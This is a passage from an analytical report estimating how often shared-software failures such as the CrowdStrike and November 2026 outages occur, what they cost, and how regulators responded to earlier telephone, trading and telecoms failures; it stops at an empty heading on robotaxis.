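If failures happen independently and at a constant average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The best estimate of the rate is the number of events, *k*, divided by the number of years, *T*:

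*k* / *T* = 7 / 10 = 0.7 a year.

Seven failures in a decade are too few to estimate the yearly rate precisely. If the true average were 2.8 failures per decade, seven or more would occur in only 2.5% of decades. If it were 14.4, seven or fewer would be equally rare. The 95% interval is therefore 0.28 to 1.44 failures a year. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − e^(−rate), which is 50% at the central estimate of 0.7 a year and ranges from about a quarter to three quarters across the interval.

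The interval accounts for chance but not for failures missing from the list. The list has no failures in the first five years and six since July 2024. A real increase that steep is unlikely, because the Uptime Institute's count of public outages barely changed between 2020 and 2025. The list is probably missing older failures.

The period since January 2024 should be more complete. It has six failures in 35 months, or about 2.1 a year, with an interval of 0.75 to 4.5. This estimate may be too high, because half of the six happened in a single unusual week, and leaving that week out would halve the rate. Two a year, with a plausible range of one to four, is still a better working figure than 0.7. At that rate, these accidents would be 10% to 20% of the high-profile outages that Donnellan and colleagues expect, which is believable given how many of those outages involve power or cables.

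| What counts as a failure | Period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly reported outage, any cause, excluding trivial ones (Donnellan and colleagues) | 2025 | 122 |
| Publicly reported outage at one of 32 online services (Gunawi and colleagues) | 2009–2015 | 85 |
| More than 50,000 US reports for one company in a day (Gioino) | Recent average | Slightly more than 52 |
| High-profile outage with serious or severe harm, any cause (Donnellan and colleagues) | Expected each year | 10–20 |
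| Accident in shared software, 100 or more organisations, at least an hour | January 2024 to November 2026 | 2.1 (0.75–4.5) |
| The same | December 2016 to November 2026 | 0.7 (0.28–1.44) |

### What clustering does to the estimate

The Poisson calculation assumes that failures occur independently. The three failures of November 2026 may not have been independent, and if a common pressure caused them, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

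Treating them as a single burst leaves five bursts in ten years, or 0.5 a year. The average number of failures is still 0.7 a year, but the chance of at least one in a given year falls from 50% to 39%, because more of the failures arrive together. The estimate also becomes less certain, with the top of the 95% interval now seven times the bottom, up from five times. It makes sense to count bursts when forecasting the date of a first failure, because only the first failure in a burst can set that date.

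Ten years of data are too few to show whether large failures cluster. The outages Downdetector tracks are more frequent, so they give a better test. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that Ookla typically counts five large outages in 30 days. At that rate, a Poisson process would produce a week with four or more once or twice a year, so the four that Gioino reports for the November week are not remarkable. However, two other weeks in the previous year had more than four, and chance alone would produce a week like that only about once in three years. One was Christmas week, and Gunawi and colleagues also found outages around Christmas and New Year, when unusually heavy use overloaded services. Failures therefore seem to cluster somewhat, sometimes because of heavy holiday use.

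### Gaps in the record and changes in exposure

No US agency publishes a running total of shared-software failures, and companies disclose their outages one at a time, if at all. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) contrasts this with cars, whose safety two American agencies evaluate. Press lists are a poor substitute because their length is often fixed in advance. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) would have had ten entries in a good year or a bad one.

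Counts based on news reports depend on how much the media cover outages. The Uptime Institute counted 27 outages in 2016 and 165 in 2019, and its total then settled between 109 and 122. Failures are unlikely to have increased sixfold in three years. Donnellan and colleagues note that the media now report many trivial outages, which the institute has stopped collecting, and they rate the accuracy of public reports as "poor". Companies that announce their own outages can also look unreliable. One social media service studied by Gunawi and colleagues averaged 23 outages a year, mostly because it announced them itself.

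Yearly outage rates also don't account for changes in exposure. In the institute's surveys, the share of data-centre operators who had suffered an impactful outage in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. Over the same period, the annual number of public outages rose from 118 to 122. Both can be true if each site became more reliable while the number of sites grew.

### The outages of November 2026

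Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed first. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle connections to the service. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect dated from a July update and did no visible harm for more than three months. Then three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Servers stopped responding, and the system automatically redirected traffic, which helped overwhelm other servers while they were recovering. The outage reached 74 countries.

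The outage began on 12 November. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's final report, puts the start at 16:20 UTC that day. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) puts it at 11:20, which is the same moment in US Eastern time. Grantham-Philips and colleagues give 11 November, but time zones cannot explain the difference, because that date was over everywhere in the world by 16:20 UTC on 12 November. The disruption ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, after clearing a backlog of email.

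The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures on Friday 13 November, in the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. The agency said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Its early findings implicate two locations. At one of them, a radio site in the Arkansas town of El Dorado, the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router.

The following Monday, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments for its customers and for people at other banks sending money to Chase accounts. Downdetector received about 90,000 US reports about Chase, more than twice as many as for any other American bank outage that year. United Airlines also delayed departures that day because of a fault in its own systems.

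On Tuesday 17 November a faulty internal update at Apple disrupted Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store, and Marriott's customers had trouble signing in. An internal NSA network that carries classified information went down during what the agency said was routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that the agency had been installing fixes for flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that some systems did "not come back up".

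Downdetector logged 6.4 million US reports in the seven days to 17 November, four times as many as in a typical week. Microsoft's outage accounted for nearly 3.9 million of them. Without it, the total would have been about 2.5 million, or 1.6 times the typical level. But problems were unusually widespread on 17 November, when Downdetector flagged 67 services, compared with 16 on a typical day.

### Coincidence or rushed patches

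Giles thinks the timing was mostly coincidence and told Gioino there was "nothing really linking the outages". Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, blames the rush to repair security flaws. AI models now find many flaws and attackers can use similar models to exploit them, so organisations install many fixes, or patches, at once. Warner called this view preliminary, and his statement did not establish a common cause, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026). In Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026), his office more firmly linked botched patches to the outages at the NSA and the banks.

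The patching explanation fits some of the outages much better than others. The evidence is best for the NSA, because a senior official named the patches. For the banks, the evidence is the statement from Warner's office and a newspaper report that, as Stanciuc notes, relied on three people describing private talks. Apple blamed an update, which may or may not have been a security patch. The FAA's new router has no obvious connection to AI-found flaws. Microsoft's defect came from a network fix whose purpose the company has not explained, and had been in place for months before it caused trouble. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures are decades old.

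Warner and Giles could both be partly right. A rush to patch could have made failures more common throughout the autumn, and chance could have put several of them in the same week.

The best evidence would be the companies' own records of changes. For each outage, investigators would need to know which change caused it, whether that change fixed a security flaw, whether AI had found the flaw, and whether engineers had skipped tests to install the fix sooner. Senator Mark Warner wants a law that would make companies disclose AI vulnerabilities, according to Walsh (2026) in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors*. Such a law would leave most of these questions unanswered unless it also covered the causes of outages.

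If rushed patches are to blame, outages should also be more common at organisations that sped up their patching than at similar ones that did not. A lasting rise in the overall rate would also support Warner, and it would show up soonest in smaller, more frequent outages. Downdetector typically records five large outages in 30 days. At that rate, ten or more would occur by chance in only about 3% of 30-day periods, so a doubling would probably be visible within a few months. At two multi-organisation failures a year, four or more would occur by chance in 14% of years, so several years could pass before anyone noticed that the rate had doubled.

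### How much more patching could raise the rate

Every patch is a change to a working system and carries some risk of breaking it. Suppose that a share *u* of failures comes from updates. If the number of updates grows by a factor *m* and each is as risky as before, the total failure rate grows by a factor of

(1 − *u*) + *u* × *m*.

Data from Gunawi and colleagues give 0.22 for *u*. One rough guide to *m* is Microsoft's monthly security update, which fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026 and about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. That ratio gives 8.2 for *m*, so the failure rate would grow by a factor of 0.78 + 0.22 × 8.2 = 2.6.

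The risk of each patch may also have increased. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. Patches can also conflict with one another. Ten patches installed together form 45 pairs, while 80 form 3,160, far too many to test separately. If haste doubled the risk of each update, the factor would rise from 2.6 to 4.4.

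Both factors are probably too high. Microsoft bundles its fixes, so eight times as many fixes does not mean eight times as many updates. The upgrades in the older data also included new hardware and new features, and a rush to fix security flaws would not make those more frequent.

Downdetector's figures are also hard to reconcile with them. If large outages had become 2.6 times as common, there should have been about 13 in the 30 days to 16 November, a period that followed Microsoft's record update, but Walker reports three. If the average were 13, a count of three or fewer would occur in about one in a thousand such periods. This does not rule out a smaller increase, or an increase in failures that Downdetector cannot detect, such as the NSA's. Some harm may also be delayed, since Microsoft's defect took more than three months to become apparent.

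Multiplying the old rate by a factor between one and two therefore seems reasonable for now, which would give two to four multi-organisation failures a year. Steinhauer expects the surge of patches to peak and then decline as organisations repair the underlying flaws. If that is right, the old rate is only temporarily too low, and a forecast for 2027 needs a larger correction than one for 2030.

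## What the failures cost and how the losses are distributed

A forecast of the first billion-dollar event needs the cost of each failure as well as the number of failures. Published estimates for shared-software failures range from under $100 million in insured loss to about $15 billion in total loss. Nearly all come from models, because few companies disclose their outage costs.

### How Parametrix estimated the cost of the CrowdStrike failure

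The most widely quoted figure comes from Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages. Five days after the faulty update, its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The figure excludes Microsoft, which had a central part in the event.

Parametrix constantly monitors the services of about 6,000 technology companies for outages and keeps records of past ones. It first estimated how many Fortune 500 companies the CrowdStrike update had disrupted in each sector, for a total of 124 out of 499, or 25%. It then used its own financial model to estimate each sector's loss. Its full report, *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500*, lists the affected companies' revenue next to the losses but doesn't give the model's formula or a margin of error.

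The average loss of $44 million that the press release gives "per Fortune 500 company" covers only the 124 affected companies. They lost $5.41 billion in total, or $43.6 million on average, and Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) correctly describes the figure as the average for affected companies. Averaged over all 499 companies, the loss was about $11 million.

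Average losses per affected company differed greatly between sectors. The update hit all six airlines in the group, which lost about $860 million in total, or an average of $143 million each, equal to roughly 40 hours of their revenue. Affected manufacturers lost an average of $6 million each. The manufacturing sector, with 130 companies, lost $36 million in total, equal to less than six minutes of its revenue. Healthcare ($1.94 billion) and banking ($1.15 billion) bore 57% of the total loss but account for only 20% of Fortune 500 revenue.

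Losses were also uneven within a sector. Delta Air Lines' chief executive put the airline's loss at $500 million (Gorelick, 2024, *CrowdStrike outage will cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion in damages*). If that figure and Parametrix's total are both right, the other five airlines lost an average of $72 million. Delta had just hired a lawyer to seek compensation, so it had a reason to estimate high. But it did recover slowly, and was still cancelling flights five days after the update.

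The $5.4 billion figure excludes foreign companies, smaller American ones and the knock-on losses of businesses that relied on an affected company. Neowin's *Systems paralyzed by CrowdStrike within 78 minutes to cause $15 billion* reports a worldwide loss of $15 billion, about a third of it in the Fortune 500. The same event can therefore appear in a dataset as a loss of $5 billion or $15 billion.

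### How much of the loss insurers paid

Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. It based this share on "past studies", not on a count of claims. Gorelick reports that Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, estimated the insured loss at $300 million to $1 billion, and that the analytics company CyberCube estimated it at $400 million to $1.5 billion. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CyberCube thought this could be the cyber insurance sector's worst single loss in 20 years.

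The rating agency Fitch's early estimate was higher, in the "mid-to-high single digit" billions. Cappelletti (2024), in *CrowdStrike Disruption*, a review for actuaries, reads this as $5 billion to $9 billion. Even the bottom of that range is more than three times the top of CyberCube's. Fitch's estimate would also mean that insurers covered at least a third of a $15 billion worldwide loss, which is hard to believe given how the policies work.

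Cappelletti explains that many cyber policies cover only malicious acts, while ordinary business interruption policies usually require physical damage. Policies that do cover system failures normally exclude the first 4 to 12 hours of an outage, and CrowdStrike published a fix for its faulty update within 12 hours. Large companies also have substantial deductibles. Guy Carpenter estimated that the update affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance.

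Public claims data is too limited to show which estimate was best. By early August 2024, more than 200 clients of the insurance broker Marsh had given notice of possible claims, which may not lead to payments. In December, Cappelletti still cited the July estimates and gave no total for claims paid. Customers could not expect much from CrowdStrike either, because it offered about $60 million in credits and software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the price of the software.

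### NotPetya, AWS and the outages of November 2026

The White House put the damage from NotPetya, the malicious update of 2017, at about $10 billion but did not publish a method. Among the largest victims, Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, and Maersk told shareholders to expect a loss of $200 million to $300 million. Property Claim Services, which collects loss data from insurers, put the insured loss at more than $3 billion. That is about 30% of the White House figure, well above the 10% to 20% insured share that Parametrix estimated for the CrowdStrike outage. Most of NotPetya's insured loss fell on property policies that did not mention cyberattacks, so CyberCube could still call CrowdStrike potentially the worst loss for cyber insurance.

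Estimates for the AWS outage of October 2025 are vaguer. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* mentions a cost of "potentially hundreds of millions". CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million. The upper figure is about fifteen times the lower, so it is of little use.

The highest figures for November 2026 come from Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that the group ranks the month as the second most costly of the century for technology disruptions. 中财网's *研报警示：科技故障经济损失已超自然灾害* (2026), a Chinese summary of the group's report, gives the breakdown. The Microsoft outage affected about 420 million people and cost businesses and users about $7 billion worldwide. The halt to American flights on 13 November cost another $1.9 billion. Together, the two cost the United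 States $6.1 billion.

Insurers expect to pay only a small part of that. CyberCube estimated an insured loss of less than $100 million for the Microsoft outage, with an upper limit of $350 million. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) also reports estimates of $300 million to $500 million from the rating agency Morningstar DBRS and $700 million from the broker Acrisure. Euler ILS, which invests in insurance risk, estimated $100 million to $1 billion, according to *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026).

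The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, well beyond the usual waiting period of 8 to 12 hours, according to Hinton (2026) in *Microsoft’s Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*. Waiting periods therefore cannot explain these low figures. Most claimants will struggle to prove that they lost income. According to Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*, CyberCube found that companies had switched to other ways of communicating and that reports barely mentioned lost revenue.

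This also casts doubt on the $7 billion figure. It works out at about $17 per affected person, which is plausible for wasted working time, but wasted time is a direct loss only if it reduces revenue or adds expense. Someone who sends an invoice on Friday instead of Thursday, for example, has usually lost nothing. In SIU News' *SIU experts* (2026), Kevin Sylwester, an economist at Southern Illinois University, said the total effect would be small if activity rebounded the next day.

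*We Let the World Down* (Ehsan, 2026) reports two estimates of Microsoft's own loss from the outage. A Microsoft executive said it would cost the company more than $200 million in revenue, and a CNBC journalist estimated nearly $500 million. Some of this is credit that Microsoft owes its customers for the downtime, so adding those credits to the customers' losses would count the same money twice.

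| Failure | Estimate by | Loss | Type of loss | Method and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | White House | About $10 billion | Total | Government assessment; worldwide |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Property Claim Services | More than $3 billion | Insured | Data from insurers; worldwide |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Parametrix | $5.4 billion | Direct | Outage monitoring and financial model; Fortune 500 without Microsoft |
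| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Reported by Neowin | $15 billion | Total | Worldwide |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Parametrix | $0.54–1.08 billion | Insured | 10–20% of its direct loss; Fortune 500 without Microsoft |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Guy Carpenter | $0.3–1 billion | Insured | Broker's estimate; cyber insurance market |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | CyberCube | $0.4–1.5 billion | Insured | Analytics company's estimate; cyber insurance market |
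| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Fitch | $5–9 billion | Insured | Preliminary view of a rating agency; worldwide |
| AWS, October 2025 | Reported by CRN | "Potentially hundreds of millions" | Unclear | Press report |
| AWS, October 2025 | CyberCube | $38–581 million | Insured | Analytics company's estimate; cyber insurance market |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Anderson Economic Group | About $7 billion | Total | Consultancy's estimate; businesses and users worldwide |
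| Microsoft, November 2026 | CyberCube | Under $100 million; at most $350 million | Insured | Catastrophe model and database of insured companies; worldwide |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Morningstar DBRS | $300–500 million | Insured | Rating agency's estimate; worldwide |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Acrisure | $700 million | Insured | Broker's estimate |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Euler ILS | $100 million–1 billion | Insured | Investment manager's estimate; cyber insurance industry |
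| US flight halt, November 2026 | Anderson Economic Group | $1.9 billion | Direct | Consultancy's estimate; United States |

### Why the number of machines is a poor guide

The CrowdStrike failure cost $15 billion worldwide, or nearly $1,800 for each of the 8.5 million machines it disabled. The Microsoft outage affected about fifty times as many people and cost about a hundredth as much per person. The two totals come from different forecasters, so the ratio is rough, but a hundredfold gap is too large to be explained by differences in method alone.

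Counting disrupted companies can be equally misleading, because the count leaves out how serious each disruption was. On the day of the CrowdStrike failure, 700 of the technology companies that Parametrix monitors reported an interruption, compared with about 300 on an ordinary working day and more than 1,000 during some earlier outages. But 39% of the 700 called the interruption critical, compared with the usual 18%.

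The difference is partly due to what the software was used for. An airline that has lost its crew-scheduling computers cannot easily assign crews, and its planes cannot leave without them. It also cannot sell the seats on a cancelled flight the next day. Email is less urgent, and most people who lost it could phone instead.

Losses also depend on repair time, which can be much longer than the fault itself, as it was with CrowdStrike and NotPetya. Parametrix found that companies relying on physical computers took longer to recover from the CrowdStrike failure than those running in the cloud.

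A rough formula for one organisation's direct loss puts these factors together:

loss = revenue per hour × share of work that stops × hours stopped × share of sales never recovered + cost of repair.

The number of machines that fail affects the repair cost and the share of work that stops, but a few machines can stop everything if they do an essential job. Parametrix warns insurers not to model future cloud failures on the CrowdStrike failure alone. Hospitals, for example, suffered badly in that failure but are less exposed to outages at cloud providers.

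### What a heavy tail is

A loss distribution has a heavy tail when a few events make up most of the total. Wealth is distributed this way, since one billionaire in a crowd of a thousand people could own more than everyone else together. Height varies much less. The tallest adult in the same crowd might be 20% taller than the average, and removing that person would hardly change the average.

The simplest mathematical description is a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. It gives the probability that a loss exceeds an amount *x*, for events already above some minimum *x*₀:

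P(loss > *x*) = (*x* / *x*₀)^(−α).

The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly losses become rarer as they grow, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. If α is 0.7, they are only about five times as rare, and if it is 1.5, they are about 32 times as rare.

When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so averages settle very slowly as data accumulate. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. The size of the world economy limits real losses, so their average is finite, but it then depends mostly on the largest possible loss, and past losses contain very little information about that.

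### Published estimates of alpha

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) reports an α of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of people whose personal records were exposed in each data breach. The value was much the same across types and sizes of organisation. *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) covers large breaches between 2000 and 2015. It reports that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means the tail got heavier, but it also reports a maximum breach size of about 200 million records.

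Converting breach sizes from records to dollars can change α a great deal. If the cost of a breach grew with the square root of the number of records, an α of 0.7 for records would become 1.4 for dollars. The power law is also in dispute. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, fitted breach sizes with a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster than any power law's.

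*What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) measures losses in money. It uses 1,579 cyber incidents from a database of companies' operational losses, and models everyday losses separately from extreme ones. Because its risk estimates vary with country, industry and company size, it gives no single α that could be applied to shared failures.

Newer figures come from a study of 69,683 insurance claims for incidents between 2019 and 2025, which Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*, describes. Half of the claims from large enterprises exceeded about $283,000, and 2.5% exceeded $22 million. If a power law connects those two points, then

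α = ln(0.5 / 0.025) / ln(22,000,000 / 283,000) = 0.69.

This value is close to Maillart and Sornette's, but two points cannot confirm a power law, because a lognormal distribution also passes through them. About one claim in 200 would exceed $220 million under the power law, compared with about one in 730 under the lognormal. Policy limits also cap the largest claims.

A more basic weakness of all these studies is that they measure the loss of one organisation at a time. A forecast of billion-dollar events needs the distribution of the total cost of a single fault to all its victims. That distribution depends on how many organisations share the faulty component, and nobody has enough cases to measure it well.

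### Two values of alpha, two very different forecasts

Suppose that six shared-software failures in ten years each cost more than $1 billion. Six is an assumption. NotPetya, CrowdStrike, the Microsoft outage and the American flight halt all have published estimates above $1 billion, and the other two allow for failures whose cost nobody estimated. With α = 0.7, the expected number above $10 billion is

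6 × 10^(−0.7) = 1.2.

With α = 1.5, it is

6 × 10^(−1.5) = 0.19.

The first value implies a $10 billion failure about every eight years, and the second about every fifty. The gap widens for larger losses.

| Six failures above $1 billion in ten years | α = 0.7 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number above $10 billion | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| Chance of at least one above $10 billion | 70% | 17% |
| Expected number above $100 billion | 0.24 | 0.006 |
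| Average loss if none can exceed $100 billion | $7.2 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Average loss if none can exceed $1 trillion | $16 billion | $2.9 billion |

The last two rows show that the mean can depend heavily on events that have never happened. Raising the maximum loss tenfold affects only such events, yet it more than doubles the mean at α = 0.7. At α = 1.5, it hardly changes the mean.

The average of past cases is unstable for the same reason. The four estimated losses are $1.9 billion, $7 billion, $10 billion and $15 billion, with a mean of $8.5 billion. A fifth failure costing $100 billion would raise the mean to $27 billion. Collecting more cases might not stabilize it. At α = 0.7, a sample ten times as large typically has a mean about 2.7 times as large, because it is more likely to include an enormous loss.

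### Why so few cases cannot settle alpha

The standard estimate of α divides the number of events, *n*, by the sum of the logarithms of their sizes:

α = *n* / Σ ln(*x* / *x*₀).

For the four losses, with *x*₀ at $1 billion, this gives 4 / 7.6 = 0.53. The 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 1.15, so the data do not show whether the mean is finite.

The interval also assumes that no failure is missing. Failures just above $1 billion are the most likely to be missing because they attract less attention. Adding two failures of $1.2 billion each would raise the estimate to 0.75, with an interval of 0.28 to 1.47. Omitting two such failures could therefore change the expected number of $10 billion failures considerably.

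Estimating an α of 0.7 to within 0.1 would require nearly 190 failures above $1 billion. At six per decade, that would take about three centuries. A forecaster therefore has to run the calculation with a range of values for α, and 0.7 to 1.5 is reasonable.

### Estimates from companies with something to sell

A sceptic could call these numbers marketing. Parametrix sells outage insurance and describes large companies in its report as typically under-insured. Cyberwrite, whose research Hinton reports, advises insurers to base policy limits on the full economic loss, which its own models estimate. It found losses up to 140 times the top benchmark for insurance claims, but it compared only 26 documented incidents, and documented incidents tend to be the worst.

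The objection is a good reason to distrust any single estimate, but commercial interest does not explain the overall pattern very well. Acrisure and Marsh Re are both brokers, yet Acrisure gave the highest single figure for the Microsoft outage, while Marsh Re expected a "minimal" effect on the insurance market. CyberCube, which sells risk models, gave the lowest figure. The victims' numbers also confirm that single companies can lose hundreds of millions of dollars. Maersk had to answer to its shareholders for its figure, although Delta and Merck were both seeking money from others.

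Exaggerated loss estimates would also affect the forecast less than the uncertainty about α does. If every estimate were twice the true loss, halving them all at α = 0.7 would multiply the number of failures above any threshold by 0.5^0.7, or 0.62. The expected number above $10 billion would fall from 1.2 to 0.74 per decade, whereas changing α from 0.7 to 1.5 would reduce it to 0.19. An independent audit of every loss estimate would help, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

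## What regulators did after earlier failures

Government responses to past failures have ranged from a binding rule within five weeks to no new rule. These responses affect the forecast because rules could lower the failure rate. Reporting requirements also largely determine whether anyone can count AI agent failures.

### The telephone failures of 1990 and 1991

Regulators did not make a rule immediately after AT&T's nine-hour failure in January 1990. Pressure for one grew in June 1991, when two separate outages cut off local service for 8 million people. On 17 September, a power failure at an AT&T switching office in Manhattan cut most long-distance lines to New York and disrupted air traffic control. *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that 1,174 flights were cancelled or delayed and 85,000 passengers were inconvenienced. Two members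 of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, were stranded at airports, including its chairman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*.

The FCC's *Amendment of Part 63 of the Commission's Rules* (1991), published eight days after the New York failure, proposed making telephone companies report their outages. The requirement took effect on 6 April 1992, nearly 27 months after AT&T's first failure but less than seven months after the one in New York. Companies had to notify the FCC within 90 minutes of any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes or more, and explain it fully within 30 days.

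The rule required companies to report failures but not to prevent them. *Telephone network reliability* (1992), from the House Subcommittee on Telecommunications and Finance, records hearings on a stronger bill that would have made the FCC set and enforce reliability standards.

Before 1992 nobody knew how often large outages happened, so GAO had to ask the companies. They listed 1,006 outages from 1990 and 1991 that each affected at least 10,000 customers for at least 15 minutes. Software problems caused a fifth of these outages but accounted for 53% of the affected customers, mostly because one outage affected 21.7 million.

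The FCC widened the duty to report outages several times. It lowered the threshold to 30,000 customers in 1994. *New Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2004) added mobile and satellite networks after a voluntary scheme had failed. On average, only 17.5 of the 28 companies in the voluntary trial took part each month, and most reports left critical fields blank. *Extension of the Commission's Rules Regarding Outage Reporting* (2012) added internet telephony but deferred a decision on broadband outages. These rules would not require an AI company to report that its agents had stopped working if telephone service continued.

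### The trading failures of 2010 and 2012

On 6 May 2010, in the "flash crash", many American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved circuit breakers for individual shares. Exchanges would pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more in five minutes (SEC, 2010). The exchanges had proposed the rules, which at first covered only companies in the S&P 500 index.

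A replacement took much longer, starting on 8 April 2013, 35 months after the crash. It blocks trades outside a moving price band to prevent sales at wildly wrong prices. It became permanent six years later under the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019).

Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost almost $460 million in a software failure on 1 August 2012. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Makes Cybersecurity Mandatory for Securities Exchanges* (2014) cites this loss as an example of the disruptions the SEC hoped to reduce with Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity. Exchanges had to comply from 3 November 2015, 39 months after Knight's loss, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity*. The regulation replaced a voluntary inspection programme. In 2004, GAO had recommended making that programme's guidelines mandatory,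 according to the SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014).

Regulation SCI covers about 50 exchanges, clearing houses and other central institutions. They must plan to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption and test their recovery plans with their members at least once a year. According to the SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2024), they must also notify the SEC immediately of a system failure and follow up in writing within 24 hours, though they can report minor disruptions quarterly.

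The regulation would not have covered Knight itself, which was a broker. The SEC left out brokers and planned to consider them separately, according to Treasury & Risk's *Upgrade to Stock Exchange Technology Rules* (2014). In 2023 the SEC proposed adding an estimated 17 brokers and making all covered institutions oversee their outside suppliers, including cloud providers. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* lists this expansion among the proposals the SEC withdrew in June 2025, less than a year after the CrowdStrike failure showed how much damage a supplier can do.

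### The Rogers outage of 2022

On 8 July 2022 a faulty network update cut off more than 12 million customers of Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company. Many people could not call emergency services, and the national debit payment system went down.

Canada's industry minister gave the telecoms companies 60 days to agree on how to help one another in future outages. That September they signed an agreement to carry each other's emergency calls, assist one another and keep the public informed. In February 2023 the telecoms regulator issued an interim order requiring carriers to notify it of major outages within two hours and to file a full report within 14 days. The order took effect on 8 March, eight months after the failure.

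### The CrowdStrike failure of 2024

The CrowdStrike failure disrupted many more organisations than the Rogers outage, but it does not appear to have led to any new American statute. A senior CrowdStrike executive apologised at a House subcommittee hearing in September 2024.

Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, including claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, without deciding who was at fault. The gross negligence claim matters most for other software suppliers, because the liability limits in their contracts often do not protect a grossly negligent company. A win for Delta would give suppliers a much stronger financial reason to test their updates.

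Microsoft, meanwhile, added a way to remotely repair Windows computers that cannot start, which would have spared technicians much of the work of July 2024. In 2025 it also began letting security companies test a way to run their products outside the Windows kernel. These changes may prevent a repeat of the CrowdStrike failure better than a reporting rule could, but they do not address faults in cloud services or AI models.

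### Rules that reach shared suppliers

The European Union adopted its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) before the CrowdStrike failure, and the act has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their systems, keep a register of their technology contracts and report major incidents. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical and inspect it directly. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months.

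The supervisors published their first list on 18 November 2025, the day of Cloudflare's outage. It named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, OpenAI or Anthropic. The list still covers some AI agents indirectly, because many banks use models through a cloud provider on it.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", whose rules took effect on 1 January 2025. The rules bind only suppliers that the Treasury has designated, which must test their resilience and report serious incidents to the financial regulators and the firms they serve. The Treasury had designated none by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

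Both regimes exist to protect the financial system, so they would largely not cover a failure that mainly hit hospitals or software companies. Within finance, they partly address Reed and colleagues' concern that a bank is responsible for managing the risks of its agents but may know nothing about risks that the model's developer created. Reed and colleagues want regulators to hold developers and deployers responsible as well, in proportion to what they knew and controlled.

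### Restrictions on robotaxis

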